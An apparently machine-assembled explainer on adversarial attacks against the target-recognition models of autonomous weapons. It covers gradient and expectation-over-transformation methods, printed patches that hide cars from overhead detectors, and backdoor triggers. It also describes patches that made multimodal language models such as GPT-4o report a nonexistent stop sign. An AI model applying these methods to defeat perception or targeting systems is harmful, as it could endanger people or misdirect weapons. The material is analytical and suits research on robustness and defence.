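# Adversarial inputs against the sensors of autonomous weapons: visual patches, radar and sonar

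## How an autonomous weapon recognises a target and how its sensor input can be manipulated

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Many of these weapons rely on automatic target recognition, which is software that finds and labels possible military targets in data from a camera, thermal imager, radar or sonar. The core of that software is now often a machine-learned model, which learns to tell a truck from a barn by training on a large set of labelled examples rather than by following hand-written rules. Someone who understands such models can prepare an adversarial input, which is deliberately shaped to make the model give the wrong output, so that it misses a tank or labels a bus as a tank.

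In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues count thousands of papers on this weakness between 2013 and 2020 and doubt that many of the proposed attacks matter outside the laboratory. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, slides from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, states that, as of March 2025, nobody had practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. It therefore matters whether a result comes from a computer experiment, a trial with real objects and a real sensor, or a war.

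### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above is close to the Pentagon's. Its Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomy in weapons, and the current version describes an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that "human" was gone. The removal changes less than it seems to, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

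Two related categories differ in what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it; the directive treats it as a kind of autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses cases that are hard to classify. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s and arguably already met the definition of an autonomous weapon. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to select and attack targets without an operator. Some analysts concluded that the Turkish Kargu-2 had attacked without an operator in Libya, but its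 manufacturer disputes that.

An autonomous weapon does not need machine learning. The Harpy, for example, homes in on radar signals, which requires no learned model. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that some autonomous weapons do not use AI and that many military drones are not autonomous. Adversarial inputs are relevant only to weapons in which a learned model labels what the sensors detect.

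Governments disagree about whether to classify a weapon by what it can do or by how its owner uses it. Anduril, an American manufacturer, markets its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Just Security therefore regards the Altius as a potentially autonomous weapon that its users reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one. The United Nations' group of governmental experts leaned towards classifying by capability. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator set the target parameters beforehand. At the group's last session, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said that the words "is capable of" apply to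 the whole characterisation, whatever purpose the designer had in mind. On that reading, the draft would seem to cover a drone that can attack on its own even if a standing order forbids it.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told a United Nations meeting. In November, a review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

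The chair distinguished between a group of targets that people have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets within which the system works out which objects to attack. If a commander orders an attack on "military trucks in this area", the commander does not choose the individual trucks. The system selects them by the model's label, so anyone who can change that label can change what the weapon hits.

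### One engagement, from sensor to strike

CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an engagement as a sequence of actions, which soldiers call a kill chain, that ends in an attack on the intended target. Machines can take over any of its functions: acquiring, tracking and identifying targets, alerting an operator to them, ranking them, timing the shot and guiding the munition in its final approach. One hypothetical example is a munition that circles over a road and is programmed to attack military trucks.

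The weapon's camera turns light into an array of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three for a colour camera. All later stages work from those numbers, so if paint, glare or a printed pattern has altered them, the software has no second view of the scene to compare them with.

The image data goes to a detector, a model that finds objects in an image and gives each a location, a label and a confidence score. For example, it might output a box around part of the image, the label "truck" and a score of 0.82. The detector is the first step in the chain that assigns labels, so labelling errors can start here. It may draw a box correctly around a truck but give it the wrong label, or it may produce no box for the truck at all.

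The system then applies a confidence threshold and passes on only detections that score above it. Raising the threshold filters out more false detections, such as hay bales mistaken for trucks, but also causes the system to miss more real trucks. An attacker only has to push the truck's score below the threshold, not make the model certain that the truck is a bush. If the threshold is 0.60 and the truck scores 0.58, the system does not pass the truck on.

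A tracker then links detections from one frame to the next, partly to discard momentary detections. Suppose it requires three detections in five frames, and the detector finds an ordinary truck in 90% of frames. The truck passes the tracker about 99% of the time. If a pattern on the roof cuts the detection rate per frame to 30%, the truck passes only 16% of the time. But the munition keeps circling, and over ten five-frame looks the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. This calculation treats frames as independent, which overstates the munition's chances over repeated looks, because a pattern that works in one frame tends to work in the next. Hiding a truck requires the pattern to work for as long as the truck is in view, while a false "truck" label on another object needs to appear in only three of five frames.

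The next step depends on the category of weapon. In a semi-autonomous system, the operator sees the cue and decides. In a supervised system, the operator has some seconds to object, and in a fully autonomous one nobody intervenes. Human approval guards against false detections better than against missed targets. In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues constructed, analysts have time for only a small share of the sensor feeds, so they review the positive detections. They may recognise a wrongly labelled bus by its windows, but they will not see a truck that the detector missed.

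A human may also approve a target before the software has finished classifying what it sees. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after the data link failed. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could continue without a radio signal, using onboard vision to identify and rank targets. In any such design, the software has to find the target again in each new frame, and it can select the wrong object after the human has given approval.

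In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Sari (2026) divides the legal duty to verify a target into four steps: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the object's legal status, and individuating it, which means identifying the specific person or thing to attack. He argues that nobody can complete this duty when the weapon is activated, because the specific target, such as a truck that will come down the road an hour later, has not yet been identified.

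Errors can also start long before the flight. Bastian maps eight points at which an opponent could attack the pipeline from sensor to model. In the months before deployment, an opponent can stage scenes that will end up in training data, alter the database that holds the data, tamper with the model, or probe the system to extract information about it. Once the system is working, an opponent can manipulate the sensor, corrupt the link between sensor and data store, degrade the model's input feed, or put a pattern in the scene. The means range from cyber intrusion and electronic warfare to objects that someone carries into a field.

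### Why a small directed change can flip the output

Engineers train a model on images whose labels they already know. A program computes the loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from the right label. It then calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, an adjustable number inside the model. The gradient shows whether the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly, and how steeply. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole set of examples until the model makes few errors.

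An attacker can use the same machinery with one substitution. The weights stay fixed, and the gradient is now the one with respect to the pixels: which way should each pixel move to make the loss *rise*? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the simplest version in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

- x is the original input, a list of pixel values.
- x' is the altered input that the model will read.
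- L is the loss, computed for the input x and its correct label.
- ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to x. It holds one number per pixel.
- sign keeps only the direction of each of those numbers: +1 if raising the pixel raises the loss, −1 if raising it lowers the loss, 0 if it makes no difference.
- ε (epsilon) is the size of the step. No pixel moves by more than ε, which is why the literature speaks of a bounded perturbation.

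Suppose a linear classifier takes an image of 10,000 pixels, each scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It multiplies each pixel by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get a score s. The probability of "target" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0 means 50%. Suppose also that the image scores +1, which means 73%, and that the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01.

An attacker now moves every pixel by 0.02 against the sign of its weight. Each pixel lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 on average, but all 10,000 together lower it by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2. The score drops from +1 to −1, and the probability of "target" falls from 73% to 27%. On the usual scale of 256 grey levels, a change of 0.02 is about five levels, which few people would notice.

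The effect on the score depends on the direction of each pixel's change. If all the weights have the same magnitude and a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.02, the effects mostly cancel. The typical shift in the score is then about 0.02, a hundred times smaller than before. This is why a model can tolerate a noisy sensor very well and still fail against a much less conspicuous change that someone computed for it.

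Lowering the confidence threshold does not make this classifier safe from attack. An attacker must change each pixel by just over 0.01 to push the score below a 50% threshold. If the designer lowers the threshold to 5%, which causes many more false alarms, the attacker needs a change of about 0.04, or ten grey levels.

The same arithmetic explains why an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to fool a model, looks so garish. A patch changes only the few pixels it covers, so it has to change them a lot. On a mid-grey surface, a pixel's value can change by at most 0.5, to pure black or pure white. At an average weight of 0.01, shifting the score by 2 takes about 400 pixels changed by that maximum. The patch therefore needs hard contrast across 4% of the image, whereas a change spread over every pixel can be too small to see.

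Real detectors are not linear, so their gradient is a good guide only near the current input, and one large step may overshoot. Stronger methods therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. They still rely on the combined effect of many tiny, coordinated changes to the input.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) gives the common formal definition of an adversarial input. For a model f₁ and a human annotator f₂, an altered version x* of an input x is adversarial if f₁(x*) ≠ f₁(x) while f₂(x*) = f₂(x), and if the two inputs lie within a set distance δ of each other, measured in the features that the human uses. This means that the alteration changes the model's answer but not the person's. Patches fit the definition slightly awkwardly because anyone can see them, but a person who sees a truck with a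 conspicuous square on its roof still identifies it as a truck.

### Kinds of attack

A hiding attack makes the model miss a real target, while a targeted attack makes it give a particular wrong label. In the best-known example of a targeted attack, an image classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. To compute such an attack, the attacker replaces the correct label in the loss function with the desired wrong one and changes the pixels to reduce the new loss. This is usually harder than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any error, because the model must choose one specific label out of many. Hiding protects whatever is under the pattern, whereas a targeted attack could in principle cause a weapon to fire on something that is not a military object.

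Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's internals, including its architecture and every weight, and can compute the gradient exactly. Someone with only black-box access has none of these, and usually trains a substitute model, computes the attack on that, and hopes it also works on the target. An attack is said to transfer when it is computed on one model and succeeds against another.

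Zhang and colleagues measured how much the missing knowledge costs. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, until it labelled 73% of clean images correctly (the match with the 73% in the example above is a coincidence). Then they attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at five levels of knowledge:

| What the attacker has | Accuracy on attacked images |
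|---|---|
| Architecture, training data and all weights (white-box) | 8% |
| Architecture and training data | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

With ten classes, random guessing would score about 10%. Knowing nothing about the model made the attack ten percentage points less effective. Keeping the model secret gave this defender very little protection, and accuracy rose only to 20% when the team blurred the substitute model's training images to imitate an opponent with a different sensor.

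That result is weaker evidence about weapons than it appears. It comes from a digital test, which edits stored data, on images far simpler than anything a drone films, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the figures will vary from case to case. They also report accuracy rather than the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the attack causes the intended error. If accuracy falls from 73% to 8%, the attack succeeded on at least 65 of every 73 images that the model had previously labelled correctly, or 89%. For the black-box attack, the figure is at least 75%. Counting all images, including those the model already got wrong, would give different rates for the same run.

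In a physical test a real sensor records a real object or signal, and the attacker loses most of the control that the formula assumes. An attacker on the ground cannot adjust 10,000 pixels inside an enemy camera, and Zhang and colleagues note that an opponent who could do so from inside the enemy's network could also launch more destructive attacks. They therefore assume that an attack on a camera or an imaging radar has to alter the object, with stickers, paint or reflective surfaces. The pattern must then survive printing, sunlight, dirt, changes in viewing angle, and distances at which a square metre of roof covers only a few pixels. Researchers have tried many methods, and those that Chattopadhyay and colleagues tabulate include patches, clothing, projected light, bulbs that mislead thermal detectors of people, and two that use sound against vision systems.

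### Jamming, decoys and other neighbours

Armies deceived sensors long before machine learning, and most of the older methods are still in use alongside adversarial inputs. The table groups the methods by what they change and by whether they would also fool a careful human observer.

| Method | What it does | Would it also deceive a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Shapes the sensor data so that a trained model errs | Usually not |
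| Jamming | Drowns the signal in noise or stronger emissions | It leaves the person with nothing to read, but usually obviously so |
| GPS spoofing | Sends false satellite signals, so that a receiver computes the wrong position | Yes, if the person trusts the position |
| Ordinary camouflage | Makes the object resemble its background | Yes, that is its purpose |
| Decoy | Imitates a target's signature | Yes |
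| Out-of-distribution input | Presents something unlike the training data, by design or by accident | Usually not |
| Poisoned training data | Corrupts the examples before or during training | Does not apply: the fault sits in the model |

GPS spoofing can cause a munition to strike the wrong target even when it classifies the object correctly. For example, a munition that has drifted five kilometres off course may correctly recognise a truck in an area where all the trucks belong to farmers.

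Jamming and adversarial inputs overlap wherever the attacker transmits energy into the sensor. A transmitter might be able to jam a radar by blinding it with broadband noise, or send it an adversarial input, a weak signal computed so that the radar still forms an image but the classifier mislabels it. Jamming can also lead to the use of adversarial inputs. Because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, engineers give the drone more autonomy, and the drone then depends on a model that an opponent can try to mislead through the camera. In one exercise that Bastian planned, one team hardens a small drone against electronic warfare by adding autonomy, and the other attacks the autonomy through its incoming data.

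Even specialists do not consistently distinguish decoys and camouflage from adversarial attacks. A slide in Bastian's presentation lists a decoy and a camouflaged vehicle as physically realisable adversarial attacks on an infrared recognition system. Zhang and colleagues instead classify methods by effect, with stealth producing false negatives and decoys producing false positives, and their study covers only stealth. The stricter usage, which separates decoys and camouflage from computed attacks, is more helpful because the two are likely to respond differently when the recognition model changes. An inflatable tank with the right heat signature should deceive a human gunner and a new model about as well as the old model, whereas a computed patch may stop working as soon as the enemy retrains the software.

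Out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the data a model was trained on, cause the most trouble in practice. A model trained on plain green trucks may fail on a truck covered in branches, even though nobody computed how to arrange the branches to fool it. When Russian crews painted stripes on their trucks, observers suspected an attack on machine vision. But observers cannot tell from a pattern's appearance whether someone computed it against a model, or whether it would confuse one. They would have to know how the pattern was made to answer the first question, and test it on the model, or at least a similar one, to answer the second.

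Poisoning differs from all of these in that it happens while the model is learning, whereas adversarial inputs in the narrow sense act on a finished model. A backdoor attack involves both stages. The attacker plants a rule during training (for instance, that any vehicle with a certain mark counts as harmless) and triggers it later by displaying the mark. Bastian lists backdoor triggers and adversarial patches as a single item, which is reasonable because they could look identical on the roof of a truck. They need different remedies, however. The defender can counter a patch by retraining the model on images that contain it, but dealing with a backdoor first requires finding out which part of the training data is untrustworthy.

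## The 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle

By 2017, researchers could reliably fool an image classifier by editing the image file, but the effect tended to vanish when the pattern reached the classifier through a camera. labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) gives the example of an altered photograph of a tabby cat, which a classifier labelled "guacamole" until a slight rotation restored the label "tabby cat". An earlier team had fooled a classifier with photographs of printed pictures, but only when the camera faced the page almost squarely. Some researchers therefore dismissed the danger to real systems.

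In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) tried to make a solid object that a classifier would give the same wrong label from any angle. Their toy turtle has since become a stock example in writing about military AI.

### What the team printed and photographed

The team attacked InceptionV3, a Google image classifier that correctly labels 78% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They had white-box access to the model. They took digital models of a turtle and a baseball, changed only the surface colouring, and made both on a commercial colour 3D printer. They drew the target labels at random, and the turtle happened to get "rifle" and the baseball "espresso".

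They then took 100 photographs of each object from many sides, choosing the views by hand:

| Object | Intended label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle ("rifle") | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball ("espresso") | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so the colouring caused the errors, not the printing. The attack success rate is the share of photographs in which the intended label ranked first, however low its confidence. When "rifle" did not rank first, the top label was usually "revolver", "holster" or "assault rifle". The share of photographs given a weapon-related label was therefore probably above 82%, and at most 98%.

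Popular accounts are less careful. labsix, the research group all four authors belonged to, wrote that the classifier labels the turtle a rifle "at every viewpoint", but it did not do so in 18 of the 100 photographs. The Asser Institute (2024), which studies international law, reports "approximately ninety percent certainty", which is the model's confidence in a picture, not how often the attack worked.

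Athalye and colleagues printed only two objects, but they also ran larger digital tests. They computed 200 colourings for ten digital objects, rendered each from 100 random views, and got the intended label in 83.4% of views on average. The standard deviation was 21.7 percentage points, so some colourings failed often. The printed turtle's success rate was close to the digital average, and the baseball's was well below it.

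### Expectation over transformation

The team's method, expectation over transformation, is the part of the paper that other researchers took up. Someone who paints an object does not control the pixels of the picture, because they depend on where the camera stands and how the light falls. The method therefore searches for a colouring that works on average over many simulated photographs. It looks for the x' that maximises

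E_{t∼T} [ log P(y | t(x')) − λ·d(t(x'), t(x)) ]

- x is the original colouring of the object and x' the altered one.
- t is one set of viewing conditions, which turns a colouring into a picture. T is the range from which the program draws those conditions.
- P(y | t(x')) is the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label y, here "rifle", for that picture.
- d measures how different the altered and original objects look in that picture, and λ sets how heavily a visible difference counts against the colouring.
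- E means the average over the conditions drawn from T.

The computation runs as follows:

1. The attacker chooses the range of conditions. For the printed turtle it covered every rotation, a band of camera distances, brightness from half to double, camera noise, and errors in the printer's colours.
2. The program draws a batch of 40 conditions and renders the object once under each.
3. It runs the renderings through the classifier and calculates how each spot of colour on the object affects the score. This is possible because, for a fixed view, every pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of colours on the surface plus a constant.
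4. It averages those results over the batch and shifts the colouring slightly in the direction that raises the average.
5. It repeats this with new conditions, and at the end tests the colouring on fresh ones.

In a made-up example, colouring A gives "rifle" a probability of 0.99 from one angle and 0.01 from nine others, while colouring B gives 0.6 from all ten. The mean logarithm is −4.15 for A and −0.51 for B, so the method selects B, even though A has the higher probability from its best angle. A third colouring that gives 0.9 from nine angles and 0.001 from the tenth has a mean of −0.79, which is also below B's. One very low probability reduces the mean logarithm sharply, so the search tends towards colourings with no very bad angle.

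The pattern still works when photographed because a real photograph resembles some of the pictures in the simulation, even if only roughly. The printer reproduced the colours badly, but the turtle still fooled the classifier because the simulation had included random colour errors.

A wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the colouring, and if the range is too wide, no colouring works across all of it. The method also guarantees nothing outside the chosen range. It is still a common way to make printed patches, according to *AdvScene* (2026), a study of how to test them.

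### The toaster patch

The turtle attack disguises an object by recolouring its whole surface. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues used the same averaging to design a sticker that leaves the object itself unchanged. Their program pastes the patch into many different photographs at random positions, sizes and rotations, and adjusts it to maximise the average probability of the target label, "toaster". Because the average also covers the different photographs, the attacker does not need to know what else will be in the scene.

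In the demonstration, a classifier called VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook "banana" with 97% confidence. After the team put the printed sticker on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in full view. Brown and colleagues attribute this to how such classifiers learn. A training photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, so the model learns to label the most conspicuous object. The patch was more conspicuous to the model than any real object in the scene.

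The team ran the systematic test digitally, pasting the patch at random places into 400 test images for each patch size. They tried patches computed on the same models they attacked, and a black-box patch computed on four classifiers and tested on a fifth. All worked far better than the control, a picture of a real toaster. The team could also disguise a patch as a tie-dyed peace sign without losing much of the effect.

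The printed sticker worked less well against an unknown system, a phone app written by someone else. It had some effect there, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. This may be partly because the team had not corrected the colours for printing.

Brown and colleagues also predicted that a detector, which labels each object separately, would report a toaster where their patch was and label everything else in the picture as usual. If so, placing such a patch beside a truck would add a false object without hiding the truck.

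### Would the false label draw fire?

Most laboratory attacks produce labels with no military meaning, but a weapon programmed to attack armed people or military equipment could plausibly act on the label "rifle". The Asser Institute's legal scenario goes further and has a weapon classify a hospital as a target. The turtle experiment establishes one premise of such scenarios by showing that a physical object can be designed to receive a chosen false label when photographed from most angles.

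A false-label rate of 82% per picture would usually be enough even if the weapon checked several frames. Under the earlier example's rule of three detections in five frames, an object with that rate would pass 96% of the time, and the baseball, at 59%, would pass 67% of the time. These figures again treat frames as independent, but the attack's failures may cluster on one side of the object, and a munition approaching from that side might never assign it the false label.

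The rest of the military reading depends on things that the team did not test.

They attacked one model, and they had all of its weights. An opponent's targeting software would normally be a black box.

The tests were done at close range. In the simulation, the farthest camera was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. When a drone spots an object at 1,000 metres and closes to 100, the distance changes by a factor of ten. *AdvScene* lists distance, apparent size and the camera's path among the factors that determine whether a fixed patch works. Widening the simulated range might help, but it would make the pattern more conspicuous or lower the success rate.

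The attack targeted InceptionV3, a classifier that must choose one of its labels for every picture. A detector can also report nothing. The 82% includes any photograph in which "rifle" ranked first, even if its score was too low to pass a weapon's confidence threshold.

Finally, they did not measure performance on video. They published a clip in which the classifier labels the turtle a rifle frame after frame, but they gave no count of those frames and used no tracker to link them.

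MIT CSAIL's announcement, *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, suggests that the method could make a bomb look like a tomato to a classifier, or perhaps make an object invisible, though the team had done neither. It also says that there was no evidence of anyone using such tricks, and that 3D printing is "tedious, complicated and expensive".

### Is a chosen label harder than a missed target?

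The printed objects caused some error much more often than they caused the chosen one. The classifier mislabelled the turtle in 98% of photographs, including 82% in which it gave the intended label. For the baseball, the figures were 90% and 59%. These results are only roughly comparable to those of an attack that hides an object, because a detector that labels a turtle a revolver has still detected an object. To hide an object from a weapon, the attacker must also prevent any other label that the weapon would act on.

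The gap matters more when the model is unknown. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) write in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* that most attacks that transfer between models are untargeted. A targeted attack has to push every model to the same wrong label, and a pattern fitted too closely to one model will not do that. They strengthened an older method for colouring 3D objects and computed its attacks on one classifier. In digital tests, the attacks produced the chosen label in 99.9% of views on that classifier, but in under 9% on each of ten others.

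Their own method adjusts a compact description of the object's appearance instead of thousands of separate colour points, which makes this overfitting less likely. Its success rate was 52% to 89% on the same ten unknown classifiers. The team then printed 20 objects, filmed each against three backgrounds by circling it with a smartphone for about 20 seconds, and counted the share of video frames that received the intended label. The rate was 76% to 92% on the classifiers used for the computation and 21% to 90% on the unknown ones. For one unknown classifier and the same ten objects, changing only the background raised the rate from 42% to 85%.

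So the first gap in the turtle experiment, attacking an unknown model, is at least partly closed, and frames from a moving camera have now been tested. Longer range is still untested, since the phone stayed near the objects. Huang and colleagues did test a detector, which reported the false label in 77% of cases, but they used rendered images on a plain white background, not photographs of the printed objects.

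Road signs are the other main example of a targeted physical attack. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) reports that black and white blocks placed on signs often made sign classifiers output the attacker's chosen label under various real conditions. These results are strong evidence that targeted physical attacks are possible in principle, but the classifiers were only identifying a single nearby object, which is the easiest setting for the attacker.

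### Targeted attacks on newer models

The classifiers in these experiments are old and small by current standards. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PhysPatch*, attacked multimodal language models, which take an image and a question as input and reply in text. They asked each model which object in a street scene would matter most to a driver, and tried to make it report a stop sign that was not there. Without access to these models, they computed the patches using smaller, openly available image models.

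In the digital test, on 992 street scenes, a patch covering about 1% of the picture succeeded in 40% of cases against GPT-4o and 15% against Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o also judged which answers, including its own, counted as successes. Two earlier patch methods, designed mainly for detectors, succeeded in less than 2% of cases against both models. A method that makes a detector miss a pedestrian is evidently little help in making a language model describe a particular sign.

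The team then printed patches for ten real scenes and photographed them with a phone:

| Model | Successes in edited images | Successes with printed patches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Targeted physical attacks have therefore worked on fairly recent models, but they failed in 32 of 40 attempts. Ten scenes are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Unlike the toaster sticker, each patch is made for one scene, so the attacker needs a picture of the place beforehand, taken from roughly where the camera will be. This is feasible at a road junction but much harder against a drone whose route the attacker does not know.

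## Printed patterns on vehicles and aircraft seen from the air

Research on overhead cameras has concentrated on hiding attacks, because a truck crew under a drone gains most if the detector misses the truck altogether. In an early example, the Dutch study *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection* (den Hollander et al., 2020) computed patches to conceal vehicles from an aerial detector. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports that these patches became less effective as the camera moved further away.

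Shrestha and colleagues cite a 2021 observation by Lu and colleagues that a patch small enough not to cover up a small aircraft is too small to affect a large one. Lu's team therefore scaled the patch to the aircraft.

In *Physical adversarial attacks on an aerial imagery object detector* (2022), Du and colleagues placed patches on and near real cars outdoors and tested them against an overhead detector. They reported that the attack, which had worked on a computer, also worked on the real cars. Researchers still disagree about how well the attack transfers to real vehicles and from what height.

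### Computing a hiding patch

Many of these studies attack YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. It proposes many candidate boxes per image and gives each an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. A patch that lowers this score removes the vehicle from the detector's output, whatever its label would have been.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, use a typical loss function for such a patch:

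L(P) = max(S) + δ·NPS(P) + γ·TV(P)

- P is the patch, a grid of colours.
- S is the set of objectness scores that the detector gives in an image containing the patch, and max(S) is the highest of them.
- NPS is the non-printability score, which penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.
- TV is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels in the patch.
- δ and γ set how much printability and smoothness count against hiding the car.

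The program lowers L by expectation over transformation, pasting the patch onto overhead photographs of cars and varying the patch's size, rotation, brightness and contrast. The loss uses the highest score because several candidate boxes usually overlap the same car, and the detector still finds the car if any one of them remains.

Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. For a strip of eight pixels, it is 7 if black (0) and white (1) alternate, and 1 if four black pixels are followed by four white ones. A blurry printer or a distant camera turns the alternating strip grey but leaves the other recognisable.

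Some smoothness makes a pattern more effective even before it is printed. Woo and Lee computed strips to lie on the ground around a car and measured how much they reduced the objectness score in edited images. The reduction averaged 33% without the smoothness term, and was about 80% with a moderate weight on it and 47% with a very heavy weight, which made the strips almost a single colour. The unsmoothed strips probably did worse because the program shrinks the pattern to fit a small image, which removes the finest detail.

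### How many pixels a patch gets

A camera with a 60° field of view, pointing straight down from a height h, captures a strip of ground 2h·tan(30°) wide, or about 1.15h. If the image is 1,920 pixels across, each pixel covers 1/1,920 of that width.

| Height | Ground per pixel | Width of a 1 m patch | Pixels in the whole patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 3 cm | 33 pixels | about 1,100 |
| 100 m | 6 cm | 17 pixels | about 280 |
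| 200 m | 12 cm | 8 pixels | about 70 |
| 500 m | 30 cm | 3 pixels | about 11 |

Each pixel records roughly the average colour of its piece of ground. If the patch consists of 1 cm squares, about 36 of them fall into one pixel at 100 m, and the camera records an even tint. At 500 m the camera can record only about three blocks of colour in each direction across the patch, however finely it was printed. The attacker can make the blocks larger, but then has very few to arrange.

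Shrestha and colleagues express the same limit as ρ = R·g/s, where ρ is the number of patch cells across one image pixel, R the number of cells across the patch, g the ground one pixel covers, and s the patch's width in metres. For a 1 m patch of 256 × 256 cells, ρ is about 15 at 100 m and 77 at 500 m. They treat detail finer than two cells per pixel as lost and blur the pattern accordingly while computing it.

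From higher up, the truck and the patch shrink together, so the patch still covers the same share of the roof. A plain contrast, such as a white square on a green roof, stays visible as long as the truck is recognisable, but the computed detail inside the square disappears at a much lower height. A zoom lens restores that detail. With a 10° field of view, the same sensor records the 1 m patch as about 22 pixels across from 500 m. Height alone is a poor guide to whether a patch can work, so a test report should also give the number of pixels across the patch.

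### Real cars from 40 and 60 metres

Woo and Lee compared a patterned sheet on the car's roof, patterned strips on the ground around three sides of the car, and strips on only two sides. The roof sheet was about 1.2 by 0.8 m, and the three-sided version used three strips, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide. The researchers trained YOLOv3 to find cars from above and had white-box access to it.

In a digital test, researchers edited the patterns into images from a side street. Without the patterns, the detector's average precision was 56%. This standard measure of detection falls when the detector misses cars or reports false ones.

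| Position | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Roof | 20% | 6% |
| Strips on three sides | 27% | 7% |
| Strips on two sides | 40% | 11% |

Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed patterns. Their control makes that doubtful for the roof, where a random pattern accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. Covering much of a roof with anything seems to make this detector miss the car. Their measurements of the objectness score support the computed pattern better. The score fell by an average of 73% with the computed roof patch and 29% with the random one.

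The choice of measure also affects the result for weather. They conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow while computing the patches does not help, since patches made without weather reduced the objectness score more. But average precision was lower with the patches made for bad weather in all six comparisons, which makes those patches the stronger attack by that measure. Average precision is arguably the more useful measure here, because a weapon acts on detections that pass a threshold.

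The physical test used printed patterns and three real cars. One set of images was taken from about 40 m up, the height of a ten-storey building, and the other from a drone at about 60 m. Together they contain 7,351 frames. The caption of the physical results table cites Du and colleagues, so these figures may come from the 2022 experiment rather than a new one. Either way, they are among the few that exist for full-size vehicles.

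Each ratio in the table is the mean objectness score with the pattern divided by the mean score without it, so a lower ratio is better for the attacker. The roof patch produced ratios of 0.20 to 0.34 from the building, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving, and ratios of 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 from the drone. If a car without a patch averages 0.90, a ratio of 0.20 lowers its score to 0.18, far below the 0.60 threshold in the earlier example. A ratio of 0.75 lowers it only to 0.675, which is above the threshold, so the weapon still passes the car on.

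Neither ratio measures how often the detector missed the car, because a mean can come from a mixture of very high and very low scores. The physical comparison also didn't include a random pattern, so its results don't separate the effect of the design from that of a large sheet of paper on the roof.

Strips on three sides of the car worked better than the roof patch in edited images, where they cut the objectness score by 86%, but worse outdoors. With two cars parked in the sun, the ratios were 0.43 and 0.75 for the strips, against 0.25 and 0.29 for the roof patch. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips work by disturbing the car's surroundings, an effect that small placement errors, shadows or a change of angle can spoil, while a roof patch moves with the car. This explanation is plausible but rests on two measurements of the strips. Strips on the ground would also protect only a parked vehicle.

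### Decals made for a measured printer

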